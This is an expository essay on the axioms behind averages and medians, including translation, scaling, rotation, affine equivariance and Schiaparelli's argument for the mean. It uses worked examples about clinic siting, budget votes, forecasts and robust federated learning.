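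If removing one voter changes a rule's score by at most L, the rule cannot satisfy the translation axiom. Removing all n voters one by one changes the score by at most nL, so the score always lies within nL of the score of an item with no votes. But if all n voters raise their reports by t, the translation axiom requires the score to rise by t, however large t is. The only such rule that scales correctly about zero is the useless one that scores everything 0.

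One rule that Allouah and colleagues propose is the quadratically regularised median, the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − x1| + ... + |z − xn|

The extra term pulls the result towards zero like a spring, and each vote pulls with a force of one. With L = 1, an item that one voter scores 10 gets a score of 1. If five voters score it 10, it gets 5, and if ten or more do, it gets 10. The rule is designed to violate unanimity until enough people have voted.

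They also construct a resilient version of the average that equals the ordinary average when all scores lie between −Δ and Δ and there are at least 8Δ/L voters. Under these conditions, it obeys both axioms as long as the scores stay within those limits. For scores between −10 and 10 and L = 1, this requires at least 80 voters.

When computers train a model together, a report of zero means no change to the model, so the origin is fixed, but there may be no natural unit of length. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* proposes a method that fits this case. It still clips towards zero, but shortens only the longest reports, to the length of the longest one that it leaves alone. With three reports, one of them possibly hostile, it shortens one. The reports 0, 1 and 5 become 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.667. If the reports are doubled to 0, 2 and 10, they become 0, 2 and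 2, and the average also doubles, to 1.333. The method respects scaling about zero, but not translation. If the original reports are shifted by −5, the new reports −5, −4 and 0 become −4, −4 and 0, whose average is −2.667, while shifting the original average by −5 gives −4.333.

### Scales with fixed ends

Probabilities run from 0 to 1. If three forecasters report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, a shift by 0.3 would turn the last report into 1.2, which is not a probability. The axioms need a restricted form for such scales, and Marichal and colleagues supply one. They require

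f(rx1 + t, ..., rxn + t) = r f(x1, ..., xn) + t

only for "admissible" choices of r > 0 and t, those for which every rxi + t still lies between 0 and 1. The three forecasts above admit shifts from −0.2 to 0.1. A list that contains both 0 and 1 admits no shift by itself, but one can shrink it and then shift it.

The restriction does not weaken the axioms much. Marichal and colleagues show that a rule satisfying both on an interval that contains 0 to 1, or on the whole line, is completely fixed by what it does between 0 and 1. If m is the smallest report and M the largest, and they differ, then

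f(x1, ..., xn) = m + (M − m) f((x1 − m)/(M − m), ..., (xn − m)/(M − m))

For the road example, this means f(0, 1, 5) = 5f(0, 0.2, 1). The median of 0, 0.2 and 1 is 0.2 and their average is 0.4. Multiplying these by 5 gives 1 and 2, the median and average of 0, 1 and 5.

The reason for accepting the axioms is weaker on a bounded scale, because the ends of the scale have a meaning. One alternative to averaging probabilities is to convert each probability p to the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), average those, and convert back. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99, this gives 0.909, where the plain average is 0.745. Subtracting 0.3 from both forecasts changes the log-odds result to 0.427, but the translation axiom requires 0.609.

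A defender of the method would reply that equal steps in probability are not equal steps in belief. Going from 0.69 to 0.99 raises the odds from about 2:1 to 99:1, while going from 0.2 to 0.5 raises them only from 1:4 to 1:1. This seems fair. The method does satisfy the translation axiom when the reports are log-odds, so the dispute is about which scale the axiom should apply to.

Forecasters can also report the probability of dry weather instead of rain, which replaces every x with 1 − x. It seems reasonable to require that the result then change from f to 1 − f. Marichal and colleagues prove that on the scale from 0 to 1, this requirement and admissible scaling about 0 together imply admissible translation. Swapping the ends of the scale turns a scaling about 0 into a scaling about 1. Shrinking about one end and then stretching about the other produces a shift, as with the two centres earlier.

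The log-odds method treats rain and dry weather alike and fails translation, so it must also fail scaling about 0. For example, it combines forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99 into 0.909, but if both forecasts are halved, it gives 0.364 rather than half of 0.909. This isn't a serious flaw, since halving a probability isn't a change of unit when certainty must stay at 1.

### Point reflection

A change of unit never involves a negative factor, but a change of direction does. One surveyor records heights above sea level, and another records depths below it, which replaces x with −x. The corresponding requirement is equivariance under point reflection, a homothety with factor −1:

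f(2c − x1, ..., 2c − xn) = 2c − f(x1, ..., xn)

In one dimension this reverses the line about c. On a flat map it turns the map upside down about c.

The average and both medians satisfy point reflection by the same proof as before, because reflection leaves all distances unchanged. The minimum does not satisfy it. For heights of 0, 1 and 5 m, the minimum is 0 m. Measured as depths, the same reports are 0, −1 and −5 m, and their minimum is −5 m, which corresponds to the maximum height, 5 m. More generally, reflection turns the k-th smallest report into the k-th largest. Every rule that picks the k-th smallest report for a fixed k satisfies the translation and homothety axioms, but only the rule that picks the middle report also satisfies point reflection, and a middle report exists only when n is odd.

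Whether this is a defect of the minimum depends on whether errors in the two directions are equally bad. If three engineers each report the greatest load that a bridge can safely carry, using the smallest figure is prudent, because an overestimate could kill people and an underestimate only inconveniences some lorry drivers. Point reflection excludes such caution, so it is a stronger demand than independence of the unit and needs its own justification.

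When the demand is justified, it settles the result for a whole class of profiles. Call a profile symmetric about c if reflecting it through c gives the same reports in a different order. Then an anonymous rule that is equivariant under translation and point reflection must return c:

1. f(x1, ..., xn) = f(2c − x1, ..., 2c − xn), by anonymity, because both lists contain the same reports.
2. f(2c − x1, ..., 2c − xn) = 2c − f(x1, ..., xn), by point reflection. (If the rule satisfies it only about zero, translation extends it to c.)
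3. Hence 2f(x1, ..., xn) = 2c, and f(x1, ..., xn) = c.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for the three standard rules by pairing each report with its mirror image, so the two pulls on c cancel. The derivation above does not use pulls and applies to every rule with these symmetries.

Suppose a fourth village marks (3, 3), while the other three keep their marks at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The four marks are symmetric about (1.5, 1.5), and all three rules now choose that point, as long as the coordinate-wise median breaks ties at the midpoint.

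Two reports are always symmetric about their midpoint, so with only two reporters, these axioms require the rule to return it.

### Ties

The condition "assuming uniqueness" in the propositions of El-Mhamdi and colleagues excludes ties. The average never ties. The geometric median can tie only when the number of reports is even and they all lie on one line. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it is unique when the reports are not all on one line. Suppose two sites tied for the smallest total distance in that case. Some report would lie off the line through them, and the distance to that report curves upwards all along the line. A site between the two would then have a smaller total than either, so neither could be the geometric median.

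In any dimension, the coordinate-wise median can fail to be unique when the number of reports is even. In the four-village example, both the first and the second coordinates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every point of the square with opposite corners (1, 1) and (2, 2) is a coordinate-wise median. The geometric median of the same marks is the single point (1.5, 1.5).

When the reports have more than one median, the axioms still hold if we treat all the medians as a set. They can fail only when a rule picks one of the medians. For example, the medians of 0, 1, 5 and 7 form the interval [1, 5]. Shifting the reports by 10 shifts this interval to [11, 15], doubling them doubles it to [2, 10], and reflecting them about zero reflects it to [−5, −1].

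Dietrich and List list three ways to handle an even number of reports: choose one of the two middle values by a fixed criterion (such as taking the lower), accept the whole interval between them, or choose one of the two at random. They note that the rule of taking the lower value is not neutral between values. This rule satisfies translation and positive scaling but not point reflection. For the reports 0, 1, 5 and 7 it gives 1, so reflection requires −1 for the reports 0, −1, −5 and −7, but the rule gives −5.

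The midpoint respects translation, scaling and reflection, which here turns 3 into −3. Among rules that always go a fixed fraction of the way from the lower to the upper middle value, only the midpoint respects all three, because reflection swaps the two ends. Rules that use more of the data can also do so. For example, taking the point of the interval closest to the average of all reports, which is 3.25 here, respects all three. Taking the point closest to zero, which amounts to adding a fixed phantom vote at zero, respects scaling and reflection about zero but not translation.

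For an even number of values, the *torch.median* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, returns the lower of the two middle values instead of their midpoint. Its documentation refers users who want the midpoint to another function. Applying *torch.median* to 0, 1, 5 and 7 gives 1, but reversing the signs, applying it and reversing the sign of the result gives 5. If four computers estimate a quantity with independent, normally distributed errors centred on zero, the lower median is also too low by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, while the midpoint is unbiased.

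Strategic reporters can manipulate the midpoint. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two voters who want 0 and 1. The midpoint is 0.5, but the voter who wants 0 can report −1 and move it to 0. Taking the lower value instead removes this incentive but violates point reflection. With two reporters, anonymity, translation and point reflection are enough to force the midpoint, so no rule that satisfies all three is strategyproof.

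## Rotations and stretches, where the three rules part

All three rules follow shifts, changes of scale and point reflections, so these requirements cannot be used to tell the rules apart. The rules differ in whether they follow rotations, and in whether they follow stretches that are stronger in one direction than in another.

### Turning the map

Suppose a surveyor redraws the map of the three villages with north-east at the top. Every mark gets new coordinates, but the villages have not moved, so it seems reasonable to ask that the clinic stay where it was. As a formula, for every rotation R,

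f(Rx1, ..., Rxn) = R f(x1, ..., xn)

The average and the geometric median satisfy this because a rotation, like a reflection, leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. The coordinate-wise median minimises street-grid distances, which change when the grid turns. The marks at (1, 2) and (2, 1) are 2 km apart on the original grid and 1.414 km apart on a grid turned 45 degrees.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the running example to show that the coordinate-wise median fails under rotation. Turning the map 45 degrees anticlockwise about the crossroads sends (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), so the marks (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) become (0, 0), (−0.707, 2.121) and (0.707, 2.121). The coordinate-wise median of the turned marks is (0, 2.121). Turning that point back gives (1.5, 1.5), but the coordinate-wise median of the original marks was (1, 1), so turning the map moves the clinic by about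 700 metres.

The chosen site changes with the orientation of the axes. If one axis runs along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Whoever orients the map therefore has some control over where the clinic goes.

*Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) cites a two-page note that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1948 for this observation. Haldane proposed the geometric median instead, and *Some extension of Haldane's multivariate median and its application* (1985) still named it after him. The lecture notes *The spatial median* (2005) report that Gini and others were already using it in the 1930s, but credit Haldane with essentially the proof that it is unique unless all the reports lie on one line.

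The coordinate-wise median can be adapted so that it no longer depends on the choice of axes. Grübel (1996), in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*, computes it for every orientation of the axes and averages the results. For the three villages this gives about (1.193, 1.193), close to the geometric median at (1.211, 1.211). Baringhaus and Grübel (2021), in *The quarter median*, instead use the reports to determine the axes. They look for a point and two perpendicular lines through it such that each of the four quarters contains at least a quarter of the reports. For the 76 German cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, one solution puts 19 cities in each quarter, with the north-south axis tilted by about 39 degrees.

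### Axes that are separate issues

An aggregation rule that chooses a clinic's location on a map is defective if its result depends on the compass directions, because they have nothing to do with where a clinic is useful. But in a vote on two separate issues, the axes are the issues, so a rotation changes what people vote on.

Gershkov and colleagues study rotations of the axes. If each voter has an ideal point and the group decides each issue by simple majority, the outcome is the coordinate-wise median of the ideal points. Their main example is a 1974 reform in which the U.S. Congress stopped voting on spending requests one at a time and began to vote on the overall level of spending first. With two spending items, this amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

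Suppose three legislators want to spend (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) on education and defence, in billions of dollars. If they vote item by item, each item gets 1 and the total is 2. Suppose instead they vote first on the total and then on how much more defence should get than education. Their preferred totals are 0, 3 and 3, so the total is 3. Their preferred differences are 0, 1 and −1, so the difference is 0 and each item gets 1.5. The two outcomes, (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), are the sites from the map.

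In 1974, many people believed the new procedure would reduce deficits. In this example it raises spending by half, and Gershkov and colleagues find that in general it can make the budget larger or smaller.

They judge the two procedures by their loss, the average squared distance between the outcome and the ideal points. The average of the ideal points minimizes this loss, but voters can manipulate the average by exaggerating. Any other outcome's loss is the minimum plus the squared distance between that outcome and the average. The coordinate-wise median is never further from the average than the root-mean-square distance of the reports from the average, so voting issue by issue can at most double the minimum loss, whatever the issues are.

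A good choice of issues can do much better than that. Gershkov and colleagues prove that, for very large electorates, some rotation beats voting on the original issues if ideal points on the two issues are independent and some weak conditions hold. If the ideal points on both issues also follow the same log-concave distribution, such as the normal, voting on the total and the difference achieves at least 88% of the best possible efficiency. With only three legislators, there is no such guarantee. In the example, the item-by-item outcome coincides with the average, and voting first on the total raises the sum of squared distances from 4 to 5.5.

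So the coordinate-wise median's failure under rotation can be useful, since it leaves room to design the ballot. It also gives the ballot's designer power that the axiom would remove.

Rotation has no meaning for some pairs of axes. If one coordinate is a temperature and the other a depth, a rotation would add degrees to metres. The natural requirement there is that the result should not depend on the unit chosen for either coordinate.

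### Stretching one axis

Suppose three teams measure the temperature and depth of a lake and report the changes since last year, in degrees Celsius and metres, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). These points are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on (0, 0). The unit vectors from the centre to the corners are 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero and the geometric median is (0, 0).

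El-Mhamdi and colleagues stretch this triangle vertically by a factor of 2/√3, or about 1.155, which turns the corners into (1, 0), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The stretch leaves the centre in place but changes the direction of two ropes. Each of those two now pulls left with a force of only 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²) = 1/√5, while the third still pulls right with a force of 1. The net pull to the right is

1 − 2/√5 ≈ 0.106

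so (0, 0) is no longer the geometric median. The ropes balance again at (0.077, 0), where they meet at 120 degrees.

Stretching the vertical axis by a factor s moves the geometric median to ((s − 1)/2, 0) for s up to 3. At s = 3 the median reaches the report at (1, 0), and it stays there for any larger factor. Converting metres to feet stretches the vertical axis by a factor of 3.28. The teams' combined estimate of the temperature change is therefore 0 °C if they report depth in metres, 1 °C if they report it in feet, and about −0.5 °C if they report it in kilometres.

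In every unit, the average of the reports is (0, 0) and the coordinate-wise median is (−0.5, 0). The median stays the same because multiplying a column of numbers by a positive factor does not change which of them is in the middle. Baringhaus and Grübel note that the coordinate-wise median follows separate rescalings of the axes, reflections in the axes and swaps of coordinates, and that the geometric median does not follow separate rescalings. With an odd number of reports, the coordinate-wise median even follows a change of a single axis to a logarithmic scale, since the ordinary median follows every continuous increasing transformation.

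Each median therefore passes a test that the other fails. This favours the geometric median for distances on a map, which have one natural unit but no natural axes, and the coordinate-wise median for temperature and depth, which have natural axes but no common unit. To use the geometric median for the lake, the teams would first have to decide how many metres of depth count as much as one degree of temperature. El-Mhamdi and colleagues exploit this dependence on scale in their "skewed" geometric median, which deliberately stretches the space to discourage strategic reports.

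### All linear maps at once

Rotations and stretches along the axes are enough to build every invertible linear map. Any such map is a rotation, followed by a stretch along the axes (with a flip if some factor is negative), followed by another rotation. A rule that follows both kinds of map therefore follows all invertible linear maps. If it also satisfies the translation axiom, it is affine equivariant. Dudley (2006), in *Some facts about functionals of location and scatter*, defines this as the requirement that for every invertible matrix A and every vector v,

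f(Ax1 + v, ..., Axn + v) = A f(x1, ..., xn) + v

The average satisfies this condition because applying A to each report and then averaging gives the same point as averaging first and then applying A. Each median fails the condition because it fails one of the two component tests.

Affine equivariance is attractive when no one way of describing the reports is privileged. For example, a budget for two items can be written as (education, defence) or as (education, total). Converting one to the other is a linear map, but neither a rotation nor a stretch along the axes. An affine-equivariant rule gives the same budget under both descriptions.

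### Why three reports leave only the average

The requirement is much stronger than it looks. Suppose that f is anonymous and affine equivariant, and that a, b and c are three reports in the plane that do not lie on one line. Then f must return their average:

1. Some invertible affine map T sends a to b, b to c and c to a, because an affine map can carry the corners of any triangle to the corners of any other, in any order.
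2. T only permutes the three reports, so anonymity gives f(Ta, Tb, Tc) = f(a, b, c).
3. Affine equivariance gives f(Ta, Tb, Tc) = T f(a, b, c). Hence T leaves the point f(a, b, c) where it is.
4. Every point of the plane equals αa + βb + γc for exactly one choice of α, β and γ with α + β + γ = 1. T sends this point to αb + βc + γa, so the point stays in place only if α = β = γ = 1/3.

For an equilateral triangle, T is a rotation by 120 degrees, so the geometric median, which rotates with its inputs, must agree with the average. Every other triangle is a stretched equilateral one, so an affine equivariant rule that agrees with the average on equilateral triangles agrees with it on all triangles.

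Choosing the units based on the reports does not avoid this conclusion. For instance, a rule could use the variances and covariance of the reports to rescale them until they are equally spread in all directions, take the geometric median, and undo the rescaling. This rule is affine equivariant. But the rescaling turns any three reports that are not on a line into an equilateral triangle, so the rule returns their average, as the proof shows it must.

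The consequence for dishonest reporting is severe. Suppose two councils honestly mark (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the third wants the clinic at (10, 0). It reports

3 × (10, 0) − (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (27, −3)

and the average of the three marks is (10, 0). The same trick reaches every point that is not on the line through the two honest marks, and it works against every anonymous, affine-equivariant rule, since for three such reports they are all the same rule. Both medians return (2, 1) for these marks.

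With more reports, some rules other than the average are also affine-equivariant. One such rule applies to four marks in the plane, no three of them on a line. If one mark lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the rule returns that mark. Otherwise the four marks are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the rule returns the point where its diagonals cross. Affine maps send lines to lines and the inside of a triangle to the inside of its image, so the rule is affine-equivariant. For (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4) it returns (1.5, 1.5), while the average is (1.75, 1.75). If the last mark moves to (400, 400), the rule still returns (1.5, 1.5), but the average moves to (100.75, 100.75). Rules for larger groups can therefore combine affine equivariance with resistance to false reports to some extent, although the two requirements remain in tension.

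Which groups count as larger depends on the number of coordinates. The proof works the same way for any n reports in general position, meaning none of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others. In d-dimensional space, up to d + 1 reports can be in general position. So when a few dozen computers each report a vector with millions of coordinates, affine equivariance practically always forces the average.

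Dudley gives a related theorem with no limit on the number of reports. It also requires equivariance under singular maps, which flatten the space onto a line or a plane. In two or more dimensions, the average is the only anonymous rule that meets this requirement. Dudley credits the result to earlier work by Obenchain and Rousseeuw.

The legislators' budget shows why the extra requirement is so restrictive. Replacing each pair (education, defence) with its total is a flattening, so under the requirement, combining the three preferred totals must give the same number as combining each item separately and adding the results. The coordinate-wise median violates this, since it gives 3 for the totals and 1 + 1 = 2 for the items.

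In general, flattening onto one axis shows that the result in each coordinate depends only on the reports in that coordinate. Swapping the axes shows that every coordinate uses the same formula g. Flattening onto the total then gives g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v) for any two columns of numbers u and v. Together with correct scaling, this makes g a weighted sum of the reports. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and unanimity makes them add up to 1.

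### Staying among the reports

The last test is whether the result lies in the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three points that are not on a line, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners. If every report has a property that weighted averaging preserves, such as "the shares add up to 100%", then every point in the hull has it too.

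The average lies in the hull by definition. The geometric median does too, because at any point outside the hull the ropes all pull towards the same side, so their pulls cannot cancel.

The coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull of the reports. Suppose three people must divide a budget among three departments, and each wants to give everything to a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the result is (0, 0, 0) and no department gets anything. The average and the geometric median are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the coordinate-wise median is unsuitable for dividing a budget.

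Rescaling the medians so that they add up to 1 works for less extreme reports. If the proposals are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives the budget (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). But no rescaling can turn medians of (0, 0, 0) into a budget.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give covariance matrices as another case. Suppose three analysts estimate the variances of two quantities and the covariance between them:

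| Analyst | First variance | Second variance | Covariance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 |

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, and it cannot exceed 1. The medians give a correlation of 2, so no pair of quantities could have these variances and this covariance.

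A result outside the hull is also bad for the reporters if they only want it to be close to their own reports. For any point outside the hull, the nearest point of the hull is closer to every report. In the budget example, moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) reduces the distance to each report from 1 to 0.816, so all three people would agree to the move.

This problem cannot arise on a map when the number of reporters is odd. Gershkov and colleagues note that the ordinary coordinate-wise median can leave the hull only in three or more dimensions. In two dimensions it stays inside because two majorities always overlap. If the median were outside the hull, say to the south-west of all the reports, then no report would be both as far west and as far south as the median. But a majority of the reports are at least as far west and a majority are at least as far south, so some report must be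 both. This argument fails in three dimensions because three majorities need not have a common member. In the budget example, for each department, two of the three people want to give it nothing, yet nobody wants to give nothing to all three.

With an even number of reports, the tie-breaking rule matters even on a map. For the reports (0, 1) and (1, 0), taking the lower of the two middle values in each coordinate gives (0, 0), which is not on the line segment between the two reports.

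The table below collects the results for the three rules, with ties in the medians broken at the midpoint.

| Requirement | Average | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homothety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Point reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate rescaling of each axis | Yes | No | Yes |
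| All invertible linear maps | Yes | No | No |
| Result always in the convex hull | Yes | Yes | No |

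## How many rules satisfy the axioms, and what singles out the average

Full affine equivariance leaves only the average for small groups, but that argument needs at least two dimensions. On a line, affine equivariance is just equivariance under translation, homothety and point reflection, and many rules satisfy all three. These rules can be characterized exactly, which shows what any further condition must exclude to leave only the average.

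### One free function

If a rule satisfies translation and homothety, its results for lists that run from 0 to 1 determine all the others. Marichal and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function F on such lists gives a rule satisfying both axioms. The rule rescales the reports to run from 0 to 1, applies F and undoes the rescaling. If m is the smallest report and M the largest, the result is m + (M − m)F, or the common value when all reports are equal. Marichal and colleagues credit Aczél and Roberts with a similar result for reports anywhere on the line.

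With two reports, the only lists to decide are (0, 1) and (1, 0). A rule that returns 1 for the first list and 0 for the second always follows the second reporter. Anonymity requires the same number c for both lists, so the rule is

f(x1, x2) = minimum + c × (maximum − minimum)

Here c = 0 gives the minimum, c = 1/2 the average and c = 1 the maximum. With c = 1/4, reports of 1 and 5 give 2. Raising a report never lowers the result if and only if c is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

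With three reports, the shape of the list depends on one number, the relative position of the middle report:

t = (middle − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

An anonymous rule then has the form m + (M − m) φ(t), where φ can be any function on the interval from 0 to 1. For the councils at kilometres 0, 1 and 5, t is 0.2.

| φ(t) | Rule | Result for 0, 1, 5 | Point reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minimum | 0 | No |
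| t | Median | 1 | Yes |
| (1 + t)/3 | Average | 2 | Yes |
| 1/2 | Midrange, halfway between the extremes | 2.5 | Yes |
| 1 | Maximum | 5 | No |
| t² | No usual name | 0.2 | No |
| 3t² − 2t³ | No usual name | 0.52 | Yes |

Reflecting the line turns t into 1 − t, so point reflection is equivalent to φ(t) + φ(1 − t) = 1. This forces φ(1/2) = 1/2. Otherwise, the condition leaves φ free on one half of the interval, and its values there determine its values on the other half.

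The rule in the last row satisfies the axioms but has a defect. If council C raises its proposal from 5 to 10, the result falls from 0.52 to 0.28. Requiring that a higher report never lower the result excludes this rule, but many sensible ones remain. *The Mean* notes that any fixed mixture of the average and the median still qualifies. An equal mixture gives 1.5 for the three councils.

### More freedom in more dimensions

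The axioms leave more freedom as the list gets longer. A list of n numbers has n degrees of freedom. Shifting removes one and rescaling another, leaving n − 2 numbers to describe the list's shape. Anonymity makes a rule treat all orderings of a list alike, which reduces the number of separate cases but not the number of variables.

In d dimensions, n reports have nd coordinates. Shifts account for d of them and scaling for one, because a homothety scales all directions equally. The remaining nd − d − 1 numbers describe the shape of the reports. Three marks on a map have 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 such numbers, and for each shape the rule must supply both coordinates of a site. Someone designing a rule for the map therefore has to choose two functions of three variables, rather than the one function of one variable needed for three reports on a line. For 25 computers that each report a vector with 1,000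 coordinates, 23,999 numbers describe the shape, compared with 23 when each reports a single number.

The same count explains why affine equivariance was so restrictive for three marks. Affine maps of the plane have six degrees of freedom, and three marks have six coordinates, so no numbers are left to describe the triangle's shape. Shifts, scaling and rotations together have only four degrees of freedom, so a rule that is equivariant under all three can still depend on two angles of the triangle.

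### Schiaparelli's three conditions

Anyone who wants the average and nothing else has to add a condition. In 1875, the astronomer Schiaparelli, in *Sur le principe de la moyenne arithmétique*, offered one that he regarded as plain impartiality. His problem was to combine n equally exact observations of one quantity. He required the following:

- **Unit:** multiplying every observation by k multiplies the result by k.
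- **Origin:** adding the same amount to every observation adds it to the result.
- **Equal effect:** a small change in one observation changes the result by the same amount, whichever observation it is.

The unit condition is the homothety axiom, and the origin condition is the translation axiom. The proof uses the influence of report i, which is the rate ∂F/∂aᵢ at which the result F changes with that report.

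1. Raise every report by a tiny amount ε. By the origin condition the result rises by ε, and this rise is the sum of the effects of the n separate changes. The influences therefore add up to 1.
2. By the equal-effect condition they are all the same, so each is 1/n at every profile. The result must then be the average plus some constant.
3. The unit condition makes the constant zero, since otherwise doubling the reports would not double the result.

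The average plus 1 would qualify without the unit condition, and half the average would qualify without the origin condition. Only the equal-effect condition excludes the median.

Equal influence at every profile is much stronger than anonymity, since the median is anonymous but gives the middle report all the influence. The geometric mean is also anonymous, but for masses of 1, 2 and 4 kg the influences are 0.667, 0.333 and 0.167, so a one-gram error in the lightest reading changes the result four times as much as the same error in the heaviest. Equal influence at every profile does imply anonymity, because if moving a small amount from one report to another never changes the result, the result can depend only on the total.

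### Adding up measurements

Schiaparelli argues directly for equal effect. If an error in one observation changes the result more than the same error in another, the rule treats the two observations as unequally exact, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally exact. He also gives a longer argument about measuring a length in two parts.

Suppose surveyors measure part A of a road n times and part B n times, all with equal care. They can add each measurement of A to a measurement of B, treat the n sums as measurements of the whole road, and combine them. Nothing indicates which measurement of B belongs with which measurement of A, so, Schiaparelli argues, the pairing must not affect the result. Let both parts have the measurements 0, 1 and 5, counted in metres above some round figure:

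| Order of B's measurements | Sums with A's 0, 1, 5 | Median of sums | Average of sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 | 0, 2, 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 5 | 5 | 4 |

The other four pairings give medians of 1, 5, 5 and 6, while the average is 4 every time. To show that all measurements have equal effect, Schiaparelli makes part B very short. Each measurement in B then changes the result by its own size times the influence of the measurement in A it is paired with. Shuffling B's measurements leaves the total change the same only if all the influences are equal.

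A defender of the median can avoid pairing altogether by taking the median of each part and adding them, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. A defender can also reply that the pairing is often not arbitrary. If three surveyors each measure both parts, each surveyor's two numbers belong together, perhaps because one surveyor uses a stretched tape. Anonymity allows the surveyors to swap names, but each pair of numbers stays together. Schiaparelli's argument requires the result to stay the same when one list is shuffled and the other is not. *The Mean* objects to this feature of additivity, the requirement that aggregating sums must give the same number as summing the aggregates, and calls it "much too restrictive".

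That objection seems right as far as axioms go. The summing argument shows that the median is awkward for certain calculations, but it doesn't show that using the median is unfair to any surveyor.

### Is equal influence a matter of fairness?

Schiaparelli claims more broadly that every rule other than the average either violates the unit or origin condition, which he calls absurd, or weights observations unequally according to where they lie among the others. The median of 0, 1 and 5 fits this claim because it gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0. Applied to councils rather than telescope observations, this looks like a complaint that the median is unfair to A and C, whose weights are 0.

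The reply is that anonymity already gives everyone the same prospects. The origin condition makes the influences add up to 1 under any rule for which they are well defined. If the councils are equally likely to hold the three positions in any order, each therefore has an expected influence of 1/3. Under the average, each council's influence is always 1/3, while under the median it is 1 with probability 1/3. So the dispute is about whether influence must be equal every time or only in expectation. Equality in expectation does not help a remote village that is always at the end of the road, because it will never report the middle value.

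The average does badly under a different idea of equality. Galton (1907) argued that a vote on a quantity must be settled by the median, because a majority of voters opposes any other estimate. The average of the three proposals puts the clinic at kilometre 2, which A and B both think is too far along, whereas the median, kilometre 1, beats any other location in a majority vote. According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton made this argument in a paper called "One Vote, One Value", and one of his examples was a jury assessing damages.

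Schiaparelli could also have appealed to equal influence, but that principle leads to different rules depending on what is made equal. If each person casts one equal vote to move the result up or down, the result is the median. If each person's influence is instead measured in kilometres of correction, and every kilometre counts equally, the result is the average. On a map, if each person pulls the result towards their own point with equal strength, the result is the geometric median. The kind of equality that leads to the average also allows a single wild report to move the result any distance.

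For measurements, Schiaparelli's argument faces a further difficulty, which he saw but drew the opposite conclusion from. When errors follow Gauss's law, the most probable value is the average. For some other laws it is not, and Schiaparelli rejects those values because finding them means weighting each observation by its position. But the position of an observation can be evidence. Suppose errors have a probability density proportional to e^(−|error|), under which large errors are far more common than under Gauss's law. The probability of the whole set of observations is then proportional to

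e^(−(|x1 − c| + ... + |xn − c|))

where c is the true value. This is largest when the sum of distances is smallest, which is at the median. The instruments were equally good beforehand, but a reading far from the rest still deserves no extra say for being far away. Equal influence is therefore a consequence of a particular law of errors, and impartiality towards the observers does not require it.

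### The assumption of smoothness

Another weak point of Schiaparelli's proof is that it uses calculus, and so assumes that a rule's influences exist and vary smoothly. He says that his use of Taylor's series to derive the origin condition is free of all objection. The smoothness assumption can entirely replace the equal-effect condition. *The Mean* proves that the average is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, translation and scaling by positive and negative factors, and whose influences exist everywhere and are continuous at the profile where every report is 0.

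The proof starts from homothety, f(λx1, ..., λxn) = λf(x1, ..., xn), which implies that each report's influence is the same at the scaled profile (λx1, ..., λxn) as at the original one. As λ approaches 0, the scaled profile approaches the zero profile, where every report is 0, so by continuity each influence equals its value at the zero profile. The influences are therefore the same at all profiles, which makes the rule a weighted sum. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and translation makes them add up to 1.

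The median escapes because its influences jump where all the reports meet. However close to zero the three reports are, the one in the middle has all the influence, and which report that is can change with a tiny nudge. Any other rule that satisfies the axioms must have a similar irregularity there, though it can be perfectly smooth everywhere else. One example, written with di for the distance of report i above or below the average, is

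average − (d1³ + ... + dn³)/(d1² + ... + dn²)

For 0, 1 and 5, the deviations are −2, −1 and 3, and the result is 2 − 18/14, or about 0.714. The rule satisfies anonymity, translation, homothety and point reflection, and it is smooth at every profile except those where all the reports agree.

*The Mean* rejects smoothness as an axiom because it seems to serve mainly to exclude the median. It is hard to see why a town should care whether its rule has a kink at unanimity.

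### Replacing a group by its own mean

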